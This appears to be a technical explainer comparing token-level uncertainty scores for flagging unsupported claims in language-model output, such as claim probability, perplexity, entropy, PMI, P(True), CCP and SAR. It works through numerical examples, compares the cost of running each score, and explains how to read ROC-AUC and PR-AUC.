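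Whether a score uses the top token's probability or the written token's can matter a lot for the claims a system would flag first. On 698 hand-labelled answers, Dentan and colleagues found almost the same ROC-AUC for both versions, but average precision among the highest-ranked claims, up to a recall of 20%, was 69% with the top token's probability and 45% with the written token's. On the automatically labelled answers from *MUCH*, the gap was smaller, at 88% to 85%.

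Sampling settings may explain the difference, though this is a guess. *MUCH* sampled only from the 20 most probable tokens and cut off the least probable part of the distribution, so very rare tokens seldom appeared. Most of the 698 answers came from Mu-SHROOM, whose organisers used various settings. If some of these allowed rare tokens, a single odd word could put a true claim at the top of the list.

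Even with greedy decoding, "maximum" is a loose description, because choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable sentence. For example, greedy decoding would choose a first token at 0.6 followed by one at 0.5, with a joint probability of 0.30, and miss a first token at 0.4 followed by one at 0.9, with a joint probability of 0.36.

### Perplexity and the effect of length

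Perplexity uses the same probabilities but averages their logs over the number of tokens, $|C|$:

$$U_{\text{Perp}}(C) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j \in C} \log P(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x)\right)$$

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It equals 1 if every token had a probability of 1, and it has no upper limit. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step.

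In a hypothetical example, claim A has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.95. Claim B has eight tokens, each with a probability of 0.87.

| | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Product of probabilities | 0.342 | 0.328 |
| Claim probability score (one minus the product) | 0.658 | 0.672 |
| Perplexity | 1.31 | 1.15 |

Claim probability ranks B as more uncertain, while perplexity ranks A as more uncertain. A short identity explains the disagreement:

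$$-\log \prod_{j \in C} P(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x) = |C| \cdot \log U_{\text{Perp}}(C)$$

The total is 4 × 0.268 = 1.07 for A and 8 × 0.139 = 1.11 for B. B's total is slightly higher because it has twice as many tokens, although they are less surprising on average.

Claim probability multiplies the probabilities of a claim's tokens, so each extra token can raise the uncertainty score but never lower it. Four tokens at 0.95 give a product of 0.81, and twenty give 0.36. A long claim made up of fairly predictable words can therefore score as more uncertain than a short claim that contains a real guess.

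Perplexity has the opposite weakness, because high-probability tokens can hide a guess. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.1 and the others have 0.98. Perplexity is 1.81 with three of the others and falls to 1.18 with fifteen, barely above claim B's, although the guessed token's probability is still 0.1. The product hardly changes, going from 0.094 to 0.074.

The way a model splits words into tokens causes a similar problem. Suppose a model gives a surname a probability of 0.5. If the surname is a single token, its perplexity is 2. If it takes four tokens and the last three are certain once the first is written, its perplexity is 1.19. The product of the token probabilities is 0.5 either way. This is a good argument for using the product when names and numbers matter, and when comparing models or languages with different tokenizers.

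Whether A or B should get the higher score depends on the words, which neither formula takes into account. A is the one to check if its 0.5 belongs to a year, but there may be nothing wrong with A if the 0.5 belongs to "the".

Vashurin and colleagues grouped whole outputs by length, across seven datasets and two models of 7 and 12 billion parameters. They discarded the most uncertain outputs and measured how much the average quality of the rest improved. On their scale, discarding outputs in the best possible order scores 1 and discarding them in random order scores 0.

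| Output length in characters | 1–2 | 7–24 | 86–138 | 139–210 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| PMI | 0.44 | 0.11 | −0.28 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| Conditional PMI | 0.26 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.11 | −0.12 |

Perplexity did no better than sequence probability on long outputs, and often did worse, even though it is normalised by length. Short outputs came mostly from question answering and long ones from other tasks such as summarisation, so the decline in performance on longer outputs is partly due to the difference in tasks. The decline was also measured on whole outputs, which are usually much longer than a single claim.

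Length can make claim probability seem better at detecting unsupported claims than it is. If longer claims are more often unsupported, perhaps because they contain more details, a score that rises with length will find some of them even if it measures nothing about the facts. A simple check is to rank the claims by number of tokens alone and compare how well that ranking detects unsupported claims.

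### Token entropy

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one position:

$$H_j = -\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at position $j$. For the three prices, with probabilities of 60%, 37% and 3%, the entropy is 0.78 using natural logarithms. When "699" has a probability above 99%, the entropy is about 0.03. Toney-Wails and Wails use base-2 logarithms, which multiply every value by 1.44. This leaves the ranking unchanged, but a threshold set in one unit won't work in the other.

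Entropy, like the top token's probability, does not depend on which token the model wrote, so it is the same whether the answer contains a likely price or an unlikely one.

A long tail of improbable tokens can inflate the entropy of the next-token distribution. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and a thousand others share the remaining 0.1 equally. The entropy is 1.02 nats, higher than the 0.69 nats of an even split between two birth years, although the even split looks far more like a guess.

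Many systems record only the few most probable tokens at each position, so the entropy depends on how they treat the rest. Toney-Wails and Wails could get 20 tokens per position from OpenAI and DeepSeek, and assigned the remaining probability to a single "other" token. Dentan and colleagues rescale the recorded probabilities to sum to one. With 20 recorded tokens, the entropy in the long-tail example falls from 1.02 to 0.34 with the first method and to 0.02 with the second. Both methods can only lower entropy, but this may do no harm if the tail is mostly noise. In *MUCH*, keeping 5, 10 or 24 tokens made almost no difference to ROC-AUC.

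A claim's score can be the mean or the maximum entropy of its tokens. Like perplexity, the mean dilutes the effect of a single uncertain token in a long claim. The maximum preserves that effect, but it depends on one token, where entropy may be high because the model could have mentioned several things next. The maximum also tends to be higher for longer claims because they have more tokens. Fadeeva and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the maximum worked noticeably better than the mean or the minimum, and was generally slightly better than perplexity.

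### PMI

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares each token's probability with and without the prompt. The version that Vashurin and colleagues use in LM-Polygraph is

$$U_{\text{PMI}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{P(y_l \mid y_{<l})}{P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)}$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens. For a claim, the average covers only the claim's tokens. The usual definition of PMI has the fraction the other way up, so that a high value means a strong link between prompt and text. LM-Polygraph turns it over to make a high value mean uncertainty. Someone who takes PMI from another library should check the sign before comparing results.

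The denominator comes from the original generation. For the numerator, the model has to process the finished answer again without the prompt. This is faster than generating the answer a second time, since the model can process all the tokens at once, but it requires access to the model. The logits stored in *MUCH* are not enough, because they all come from runs with the prompt.

Vashurin and colleagues trace pointwise mutual information (PMI) to work by Takayama and Arase in 2019 on dialogue, where a common problem is bland replies that would fit almost any question. PMI is higher for replies that the question makes more probable. In 2022, van der Poel and colleagues applied a variant to summarisation, where the prompt contains the document to be summarised. If a word in the summary is just as probable without the document, it may not have come from there.

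PMI, however, did no better than chance on claims in biographies in any of the five tests by Vashurin and colleagues. This may be because the answer soon repeats the relevant information from the prompt. Suppose a biography has already named Madonna. The model might then give her birth year, "1958", a probability of 0.95 with or without the prompt, and a wrong number of Grammys a probability of 0.3 with or without it. Both tokens get a PMI score of zero, so PMI can't distinguish them, although claim probability could. The name in the opening sentence is far more probable with the prompt, which makes the first claim look very certain regardless of what else it contains.

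This explanation is conjecture. It would account for results near chance, but not for results clearly below chance, such as a ROC-AUC of 0.39 on the Russian claims, though the labels for those claims are doubtful. One could test it by comparing PMI on the first sentence with PMI on later ones, or by removing the person's name from both the prompt and the earlier text.

Conditional PMI, the variant from summarisation, subtracts the effect of the unprompted text only where the model is uncertain:

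$$U_{\text{CPMI}} = -\frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x) + \frac{\lambda}{L} \sum_{l:\, H_l \geq \tau} \log P(y_l \mid y_{<l})$$

Positions with entropy above the threshold $\tau$ count as uncertain, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0$, the formula reduces to ordinary PMI. If $\tau$ is higher than every entropy in the text, only the first term remains, the logarithm of perplexity. Both $\tau$ and $\lambda$ need tuning, preferably on separate labelled data.

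Vashurin and colleagues list conditional PMI for whole outputs only. On summaries, it did far better than every other score when they measured quality with ROUGE-L, which counts word overlap with a reference summary. They suspect this result reflects the limits of ROUGE-L, since other scores did better under a measure that compares meanings.

### Combining the tokens of a claim

Claim probability and perplexity differ only in how they combine the same numbers, and there are other ways to do it. For claims A and B, the product is the only one of four common methods that ranks B as more uncertain:

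| Method | Claim A | Claim B | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.342 | 0.328 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.765 | 0.870 | A |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.788 | 0.870 | A |
| Lowest probability (maximum uncertainty) | 0.500 | 0.870 | A |

In *MUCH*, the product worked better than the two means and the maximum. Dentan and colleagues found the same for every score they tested, using answers from 16 models. The two papers share several authors and some data, so their results are not fully independent.

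Both cite Fadeeva and colleagues for the same finding, but that experiment tested only CCP, on biographies written by Vicuna 13b. The product had a ROC-AUC of 0.66 and the alternatives had 0.64 or 0.65, each plus or minus about 0.03, so the differences are too small to show which method is better.

The product may do well because it treats a claim as wrong if any part of it is wrong. The labelling rules in *MUCH* do the same, since annotators had to mark a whole piece as incorrect if any part of it was false. Longer pieces therefore have more chances to be wrong, and the product gives them higher uncertainty scores. The pieces are also short, at about five tokens each, so this length bias can do little harm. On claims that vary more in length, the product's advantage could shrink or disappear, so perplexity is worth testing again there.

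The meaning of a product is less clear for entropy. Multiplying the raw entropies would make a whole claim look certain if a single token had an entropy near zero. Converting each entropy to $e^{-H_j}$ first avoids this, because multiplying those values is equivalent to adding the entropies. Anyone reproducing a published result for "entropy with the product" should check the code to see which version it uses.

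### Function words

Words such as "the", "of" and "in" rarely make a claim false, so leaving them out seems likely to improve a score. *MUCH* excludes them from every score. Fadeeva and colleagues give them a CCP of 1, which has the same effect when the values are multiplied. This raised CCP's ROC-AUC by 0.03.

The evidence that skipping function words improves claim probability is weaker. Fadeeva and colleagues report a slight improvement in their main text, but their appendix reports the opposite, with figures of 0.59 when function words are skipped and 0.60 when they are included. Each figure has a margin of 0.05, so the experiment shows no clear effect either way.

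Perplexity depends on how tokens such as "the" are skipped. If the token with probability 0.5 in claim A is "the", removing it leaves three tokens and a perplexity of 1.13. Setting its probability to 1 but still counting it gives 1.10. Both values are below claim B's perplexity of 1.15, so perplexity and claim probability now rank the two claims in the same order.

A stopword list can also remove words that decide whether a claim is true. The English list from NLTK, the language toolkit that both research teams used, contains "not", "before" and "after". If a model gives similar probabilities to "before the war" and "after the war", a score that skips those words will miss that uncertainty.

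## Scores that question the model again or compare meanings

Token probabilities alone do not distinguish uncertainty about a fact, such as a birth year, from uncertainty about wording, such as "an" or "the". P(True) avoids this problem by prompting the model to judge whether the finished claim is true. CCP, SAR and Kernel Token Contradiction keep the original probabilities but use the meaning of the words to weight them.

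### P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which tested whether models can judge their own answers. They had a model answer a question, then gave it a second prompt with the question, the proposed answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The prompt ended with "The proposed answer is:", and P(True) was the probability that the model gave to option (A).

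Fadeeva and colleagues apply this to single claims. They ask the model about each claim and read the score from the first token of its reply:

$$U_{\text{P(True)}}(C) = 1 - P(y_1 = \text{“True”} \mid C, x)$$

The formula uses only the probability of "True", so the format of the reply can affect the ranking. Suppose that for one claim the model assigns 0.45 to "True", 0.05 to "False", and the remaining 0.50 to openings such as "The claim". For a second claim it assigns 0.60 to "True" and 0.40 to "False". The formula ranks the first claim as more uncertain. Dividing the probability of "True" by the sum of the probabilities of "True" and "False" gives 0.90 and 0.60, which reverses the order. It helps to record both probabilities and check how much falls on other tokens.

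P(True) isn't affected by the model's uncertainty about how to word the original text. It also doesn't require matching claims to tokens, so the 5% of Vicuna claims with no clean match could still get a score. But the claim has to make sense when it is given back to the model, so a fragment such as "was Clovis" would need the question and the rest of the answer with it.

Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was usually close to 0.5, whatever the answer, when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding examples mainly brought the values closer to the true success rate and did little to improve ROC-AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. So a prompt without examples may be good enough for ranking claims, but there is no reason to expect 0.5 to be a sensible threshold.

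They also found that models of every size separated right from wrong answers more easily when a smaller model had written them. A model has more trouble catching its own mistakes because whatever made a wrong answer probable the first time can also make it look true the second time. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped a good deal on short answers and less on long ones, but it requires generating those answers.

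For models that return only text, Vashurin and colleagues describe a version that repeats the question several times and counts how often the model replies "True". Ten queries allow only eleven different scores, and many claims would therefore tie.

### Whether P(True) needs a large model

Vashurin and colleagues found that P(True) was mostly no better than chance on whole answers from two models of 7 and 12 billion parameters. They suggest that such models are too small to detect gaps in their own knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues' results give this some support. They tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and the larger models were better at judging their own answers in almost all cases.

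The evidence for a size threshold is weaker than it looks, though. Vashurin and colleagues cite the Anthropic study as showing an advantage over sequence probability for models with at least 70 billion parameters, but the largest model in that study had 52 billion. Its main results also came from a prompt that helped the model by including 20 worked examples and several sampled answers to the same question. On the Chinese biographies, P(True) did as well as CCP when both were used with Yi 6b, one of the smallest models in the benchmark. Vashurin and colleagues attribute this to how Yi's developers fine-tuned the model. Training and prompting probably matter as well as size, and a poor result from a 7-billion-parameter model in 2024 is weak evidence of how a current one would perform.

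### CCP

Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty: about the fact itself, about how to word it, and about what to mention next. Their claim-conditioned probability (CCP) is meant to measure only the first. It is the probability of the written meaning, given that the model states this type of fact. If each meaning belongs to only one type of fact, CCP equals the probability of the meaning divided by the probability of the type.

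To estimate the ratio, the method takes the ten most probable words at a position, including the written one, and substitutes each into the claim. A natural language inference (NLI) model then compares the new version with the original. Such a model labels one text as entailing another, contradicting it, or neutral to it. A word that gives an entailing version counts as having the same meaning. A contradicting word counts as a different value for the same fact, and a neutral word as the start of some other fact. This gives

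$$\text{CCP}(y_j) = \frac{\sum_{k:\,\text{entails}} P(y_j^k \mid y_{<j}, x)}{\sum_{k:\,\text{entails or contradicts}} P(y_j^k \mid y_{<j}, x)}$$

where $y_j^k$ is the $k$-th candidate at position $j$. The claim's uncertainty score is one minus the product of these values over its words.

Take an invented sentence, "In 1950 she became a physician", and suppose the model had these candidates for the last word:

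| Candidate | Probability | Label | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| physician (written) | 0.4 | entails | top and bottom |
| doctor | 0.2 | entails | top and bottom |
| lawyer | 0.1 | contradicts | bottom only |
| member, citizen | 0.3 | neutral | nowhere |

CCP is 0.6/0.7 = 0.86, while the raw probability of the written word is 0.4. Most of the apparent uncertainty was about whether to write "doctor", or whether to mention a membership or citizenship instead of a profession.

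Many words consist of several tokens, so the original method builds whole-word candidates with beam search, which extends several partial words at once and keeps the most probable ones. The version in *MUCH* scores single tokens instead.

### What CCP changes and what it misses

The numerator always includes the written word's probability, and the denominator can't exceed one, so CCP is never lower than that probability. CCP can therefore lower a claim's uncertainty score relative to claim probability, but never raise it. Its benefit comes entirely from lowering the scores of harmless claims more than those of wrong ones. This fits a remark by Fadeeva and colleagues that less noise allows a lower threshold, so CCP sometimes catches errors that claim probability misses.

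It also means that CCP doesn't help detect confident errors. If the model assigns a wrong birth year a probability of 0.99, CCP will be at least 0.99.

CCP depends heavily on the NLI labels. If the NLI model had labeled "lawyer" neutral in the example, CCP would be 0.6/0.6 = 1, which means complete certainty. If it had labeled "member" and "citizen" contradictions, CCP would be 0.60. The direction of the comparison also matters. "Born in Paris" entails "born in France", but not the other way round, so if the language model wrote "Paris", the candidate "France" is neutral and is left out of the calculation.

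Facts that can have several true values are harder to check with CCP. Suppose a language model invents a film role for an actor when a dozen other films were also candidates. Because an actor can appear in many films, a correct NLI model would label the other titles neutral, and CCP would be 1 even though the language model was guessing. An NLI model that labelled them contradictions would catch this guess, but it would also raise the uncertainty score of true roles. Dates and birthplaces don't have this problem because each has only one true value.

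### Changing the parts of CCP

Fadeeva and colleagues varied one part of CCP at a time on the Vicuna 13b biographies, with FActScore labels:

| Version | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard CCP | 0.66 |
| Means or lowest value instead of the product | 0.64–0.65 |
| Seven NLI models, from 22 to 350 million parameters | 0.65–0.66 |
| NLI model sees only the two words | 0.64 |
| NLI model sees the whole sentence up to the word | 0.59 |
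| Function words scored like any others | 0.63 |
| Five candidates instead of ten | about 0.64 |

The margin of error is about 0.03 for most of these figures and 0.06 or 0.07 for those of the NLI models. Only the drop to 0.59 is large compared with these margins. In the standard version, the NLI model is given the words of the claim that come before the word in question. When it is given the whole sentence, the two texts it compares are nearly identical, and it labels too many pairs as entailing.

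Using more than eight candidates brought no further gain, and in *MUCH* going from 10 to 24 raised ROC-AUC only from 0.772 to 0.775. Ten candidates are probably enough. Some interfaces return only five, which may make detection slightly worse.

The finding on NLI model size seems to conflict with later work. Dentan and colleagues also tried a small NLI model with 70 million parameters, and CCP's ROC-AUC was about 0.56, compared with 0.64 to 0.69 for larger models. They conclude that CCP needs a strong and therefore computationally demanding NLI model.

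The number of labels is a more likely cause. The name of their small model ends in "binary", which for this family means that it has two labels, entailment and everything else. CCP cannot work properly with such a model, because it needs to separate contradictions from neutral words. Size is an unlikely explanation, since the model has the same architecture (DeBERTa-v3-xsmall) as the 22-million-parameter one that worked well for Fadeeva and colleagues. The two teams seem to count parameters differently, since one lists the same larger model at 86 million and the other at 100 million. A small NLI model with three labels is worth trying before giving up on running CCP with little compute.

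### SAR

SAR, short for "shifting attention to relevance", weights each token by how much it contributes to the meaning. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, remove one token at a time from an answer, and a separate model rates how similar the shortened text is to the original, from 0 to 1. One minus this similarity is the token's relevance. They rescale the relevances to sum to one and use them as weights:

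$$U_{\text{TokenSAR}} = -\sum_{j} \tilde{R}_j \log P(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x)$$

With equal weights $\tilde{R}_j$, SAR is the logarithm of perplexity. Claim A from the previous section, with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.95, would score 0.27 whichever token has the probability of 0.5. If that token is a year with a weight of 0.7 and the other tokens have weights of 0.1 each, the score rises to 0.52. If it is "the" with a weight of 0.01 and the others have weights of 0.33 each, the score falls to 0.13, just below claim B's 0.14.

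SAR is well motivated, since Duan and colleagues found that most tokens in answers by OPT-13b, an open model, had low relevance but together contributed most of the measured uncertainty. However, SAR uses only the probabilities of the written tokens and ignores the alternatives. If the model splits its probability between "physician" and "doctor", the word it writes is highly relevant and has a low probability, so SAR raises the uncertainty score even though the meaning is not in doubt.

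The formula above covers only the token-level part of SAR, while full SAR also compares several sampled answers. *MUCH* and Dentan and colleagues both test a token-level version on claims, using an NLI model to judge the change in meaning and up to eight tokens of context on each side. The weighting may matter less on longer texts. On whole outputs, Vashurin and colleagues got almost the same results from token-level SAR as from perplexity at every length.

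### Kernel Token Contradiction

Dentan and colleagues published Kernel Token Contradiction in August 2026 as a way to detect conflicting candidates with less computation. It needs no NLI model and runs on an ordinary processor. At each position, the calculation has four steps and uses the 24 most probable tokens.

**Step A: neighbours.** The researchers tokenize a large part of Wikipedia once, which takes a few minutes, and count which tokens appear directly before or after each token. For each token they keep a short list of the most frequent neighbours, usually three to five. Two tokens with similar neighbours, such as "699" and "499", can fill the same slot in a sentence, and the method treats them as rivals. The non-contradiction score of tokens $i$ and $j$ is

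$$w_{ij} = 1 - \frac{|N_i \cap N_j|}{\min(|N_i|, |N_j|)}$$

where $N_i$ is the list for token $i$. If two tokens share three of their four neighbours, the score is 0.25. If one token is the beginning of the other, the score is set to 1, because the model can still add the rest in the next step.

Synonyms can also fill the same slot, so this rule might be expected to confuse them with rivals. The researchers tested it on 100 pairs of each of three kinds. Synonyms scored 0.86 on average, words paired with their broader category (such as "dog" and "animal") scored 0.84, and related words that exclude each other scored 0.57, so the rule works on average. It works very well for months (0.24) and moderately well for European countries (0.48), but pairs of animals scored 0.83, about the same as synonyms. The rule would therefore mistake a model's uncertainty between two species for a choice between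 two names for the same species.

**Step B: the graph.** The 24 tokens become the nodes of a graph, and the scores $w_{ij}$ become the strengths of the links between them. With $A$ as the matrix of these strengths and $D$ as the diagonal matrix of each token's total, the method computes the heat kernel

$$\kappa = e^{-\tau (D - A)}$$

It is like placing heat on one token and letting it flow along the links for a time $\tau$, usually 0.2 or 0.3. The entry $\kappa_{ij}$ is the share of the heat that ends up on the other token. Heat spreads quickly among compatible tokens and hardly at all among rivals.

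In Step C, the method multiplies each entry $\kappa_{ij}$ by $\sqrt{q_i q_j}$, where $q_i$ is the probability of token $i$ among the 24. It then divides the matrix by the sum of its diagonal entries.

**Step D: the entropy.** The score is the Von Neumann entropy of the resulting matrix, a quantity from quantum physics that applies the usual entropy formula to the matrix's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

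$$U_{\text{KTC}} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

If all the tokens contradict each other, there are no links between them, so the eigenvalues are the token probabilities and the score equals token entropy. If all the tokens are compatible, one eigenvalue is close to 1 and the score is close to zero. Kernel Token Contradiction is therefore best understood as token entropy, reduced when the alternatives are compatible. Like entropy, it doesn't depend on which token the model wrote.

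The discount has a side effect, which shows up when one puts numbers into the formulas. Suppose two prices have a probability of 0.5 each and the other 22 candidates have almost none. With $\tau = 0.3$, the score is:

| Links among the 24 candidates | Score |
|---|---|
| All contradict each other | 0.69 |
| The two prices contradict each other, all other pairs are compatible | 0.08 |
| All are compatible | 0.05 |

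In the second case, the model is split evenly between two contradictory prices, yet the score is almost as low as if there were no conflict. Step B ignores the probabilities, so heat can flow from one price to the other through 22 tokens that the model was unlikely to write. This should matter little after "$1,", because most candidates will be numbers that contradict each other, but it could hide a real conflict between two tokens when the other candidates are unrelated words. Restricting the graph to tokens above some minimum probability might help, but the paper fixes the number of tokens at 24.

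The published comparison of the method's components is consistent with the discount giving a modest but useful improvement. Token probabilities alone gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.452, and adding the Wikipedia links raised it to between 0.457 and 0.476, depending on the length of the neighbour lists.

### What the scores cost to run

The table gives the time each score adds, as a percentage of the time the language model took to write the text. Ranges cover different settings.

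| Score | Fadeeva and colleagues | *MUCH* | Dentan and colleagues, GPU | Dentan and colleagues, CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim probability | baseline | 0.3% | – | 2.6% |
| Token entropy | – | 0.3% | – | 2.8% |
| Kernel Token Contradiction | – | – | – | 5.6% |
| SAR | – | 15–22% | 6–16% | 61–410% |
| CCP | 3–8% | 117–197% | 40–163% | 189–3,735% |

SAR takes less compute than CCP because it needs one comparison per token, while CCP needs one for each candidate. The reported figures for CCP's overhead look contradictory. Fadeeva and colleagues report 8% with their standard NLI model, *MUCH* reports 124%, and Dentan and colleagues use 46% when describing their own method as 8.2 times faster.

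Different settings explain most of the gap between 46% and 124%. The 46% comes from a 100-million-parameter NLI model given three tokens on each side. Dentan and colleagues measured 114% with the settings used for the 124% figure, a 350-million-parameter model and eight tokens on each side.

The 8% is harder to reconcile, because it comes from an NLI model of the same size. Fadeeva and colleagues give 18.5 seconds for generation with claim probability and 20.1 seconds with CCP. These are almost certainly averages per biography, since two V100 graphics cards could not run the comparisons for 100 biographies in 1.6 seconds. If a biography used its full 256 tokens, the times per token compare roughly as follows:

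| | Writing a token | Scoring it with CCP |
|---|---|---|
| Fadeeva and colleagues | 72 ms | 6 ms |
| *MUCH* | 29 ms | 36 ms |

Faster text generation in *MUCH* accounts for a factor of about 2.5, and slower scoring accounts for a factor of about six. Hardware can't explain the slower scoring, because *MUCH* used A100 cards, which are newer and faster than the V100. The NLI model did have more text to process in each comparison, but answer length may matter more. A biography produces thousands of comparisons that a graphics card can run together, while the very short answers in *MUCH* produce fewer.

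The timings in *MUCH* also suggest a large fixed overhead. With five or eight tokens of context, CCP took only 1.3 to 1.6 times as long with 24 candidates as with 10, despite making 2.4 times as many comparisons. If every comparison takes the same time, more than half of the time with ten candidates did not depend on their number. The measurements are noisy, since CCP took longer with three tokens of context than with eight. A better implementation could probably bring CCP's overhead well below 100% on short answers, though it would have to be very efficient to match 5.6%.

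The 5.6% for Kernel Token Contradiction also needs to be interpreted with care, because claim probability took about half that time in the same test. Dentan and colleagues ran the test on an Apple M4 Pro processor. In *MUCH*, claim probability took 0.3% on the same type of machine. The papers do not explain the difference, but the extra time may come from loading and preparing the data.

These percentages also depend on the language model. An NLI model takes the same time whichever model wrote the text, so with a language model ten times slower per token than the small ones in *MUCH*, the 124% would become about 12%. A provider that generates text for many users at once spends less time per token, which raises the percentage. Anyone choosing a score for a live system should measure the percentage on their own hardware.

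None of these papers reports a timing for P(True) or PMI. Vashurin and colleagues rate both as "medium" in computation, between "low" for CCP and "high" for methods that sample several answers. That rating may be too low for P(True) on claims. The Mistral biographies in Fadeeva and colleagues' study contained 38 claims on average. If each query has 60 tokens, the model has to process about 2,300 tokens to check a text of at most 256. If each query also repeats the whole biography, the total is about 12,000, unless the system stores the shared part. Models process a prompt much faster than they generate text, because they process all its tokens at once. But the computation for these queries grows with the size of the language model, unlike the computation for an NLI model.

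The 8% for CCP does not include splitting the text into claims and matching them to tokens. Splitting with a language model takes at least as long as writing the answer, so the choice between a language model and the rules from *MUCH* affects the total time more than the choice of score does. The exceptions are CCP and, on a CPU, SAR.

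## Computing and reading ROC-AUC and PR-AUC

Each score described so far ranks claims from most to least likely to be unsupported. Precision, recall and the false positive rate measure performance at a single threshold, and which of two methods performs better can depend on the threshold. ROC-AUC and PR-AUC summarise performance across all thresholds.

Both areas depend only on how the scores rank the claims. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives the example of dividing a cancer model's probabilities by 100. Neither area changes, although doctors following the model would now advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery. A high area therefore doesn't mean that a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of error.

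### Both curves from ten claims

Suppose a score ranks ten claims by uncertainty, and the unsupported ones come first, third and seventh. Lowering the threshold by one claim at a time gives these values:

| Rank | Label | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsupported | 0.33 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | supported | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 3 | unsupported | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
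| 4 | supported | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 5 | supported | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 6 | supported | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 7 | unsupported | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 8 | supported | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 9 | supported | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 10 | supported | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate. It starts at zero, rises by 1/3 at each unsupported claim and moves right by 1/7 at each supported one. The area under it consists of three rectangles:

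$$\frac{1}{7}\cdot\frac{1}{3} + \frac{3}{7}\cdot\frac{2}{3} + \frac{3}{7}\cdot 1 = \frac{16}{21} = 0.762$$

Counting pairs gives the same number. Three unsupported and seven supported claims make 21 pairs. The unsupported claim at rank 1 is above all seven supported claims, the one at rank 3 is above six, and the one at rank 7 is above three, so 16 of the 21 pairs are in the right order.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Its usual summary is average precision, the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the unsupported claims:

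$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{3} + \frac{3}{7}\right) = 0.698$$

Many papers call this number PR-AUC. Others use that name for the area computed by joining the points with straight lines, which can give a very different result when claims have tied scores.

### What happens when the mix of claims changes

Adding a second copy of every supported claim next to the original in the ranking leaves ROC-AUC at 32/42 = 0.762, because the score separates supported and unsupported claims as well as before. But twice as many supported claims now rank above the second and third unsupported ones, so precision at those points falls to 2/4 and 3/11, and average precision drops to 0.591.

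The reason is easy to derive. Take $N$ claims with base rate $\pi$, and a threshold with recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$. The system flags $\pi R N$ unsupported claims and $(1-\pi) F N$ supported ones, so

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) F}$$

The ROC curve uses only $R$ and $F$. Precision also depends on $\pi$, so it can change a great deal while $R$ and $F$ stay the same. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated one classifier at two class ratios. At the same point on the ROC curve, precision was 0.87 with nine negatives for each positive and 0.39 with 99. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a similar example: average precision falls from 0.918 to 0.463 when the share of positives drops from 50% to 5%, while the ROC curve does not change.

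This stability of ROC-AUC has a condition attached, which is that the added claims resemble the old ones. Suppose that, instead of copying the supported claims, one adds seven trivial ones that all land at the bottom of the ranking. The base rate falls by just as much, but the effect on the two measures is reversed:

| Test set | Base rate | ROC-AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten claims | 30% | 0.762 | 0.698 |
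| Each supported claim twice | 17.6% | 0.762 | 0.591 |
| Seven trivial supported claims added | 17.6% | 0.881 | 0.698 |

Richardson and colleagues found this pattern in real antibody data. Only PR-AUC changed when they added negatives sampled at random from the existing ones, and only ROC-AUC changed when they added negatives that scored below every positive.

The trivial case is a problem in claim detection, where neutral words such as "he" and "on" in HalluEntity can raise ROC-AUC in this way. Splitting text into smaller pieces can have the same effect, so ROC-AUC values from datasets split into different units are not comparable either.

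### The floors

A random ranking is as likely to put an unsupported claim above a supported one as below it, so its ROC-AUC is 0.5 on average, whatever the base rate. It also flags the same share of both classes on average at every threshold, so $R = F$ in the formula and precision equals the base rate $\pi$. The precision-recall curve is then a flat line at $\pi$, and the area under it, the PR-AUC, is also $\pi$.

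In small test sets the floor for average precision is higher than that. With $n$ claims, $m$ of them unsupported, the expected value for a random order is

$$\frac{m-1}{n-1} + \frac{H_n}{n}\left(1 - \frac{m-1}{n-1}\right), \qquad H_n = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$$

A random ranking of the ten claims has an expected average precision of 0.45, higher than the base rate of 0.30, so 0.698 is less impressive than it seemed. The difference is negligible in sets of several thousand claims, but it matters in smaller sets such as GPT-4's 200 Arabic claims, 15 of which are unsupported. The base rate there is 7.5%, and the expected average precision of a random ranking is 9.8%.

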